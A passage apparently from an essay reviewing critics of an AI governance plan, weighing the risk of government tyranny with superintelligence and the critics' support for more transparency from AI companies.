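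If the added risk of tyranny with superintelligence is 20 points, however, the plan isn't worthwhile at any probability. Powerful AI makes both an unregulated company and a government that monitors everyone's AI more dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this point when it argues that anyone who isn't alarmed by such monitoring isn't taking AI seriously. One commenter on the response to Krier likewise believes in superintelligence and remains sceptical of Plan A. So expectations about AI explain much of the disagreement, but people also differ over whether to trust governments to give up power they could keep.

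The critics are more open to transparency than their attacks on the plan suggest. Naam favours more of it, including outside audits. Krier agrees that people could demand a lot more from AI companies, though he opposes making them publish their algorithms. The critical essay supports public understanding of how companies train their models and expresses a hope that AI safety advocates will stop calling for that knowledge to stay secret.
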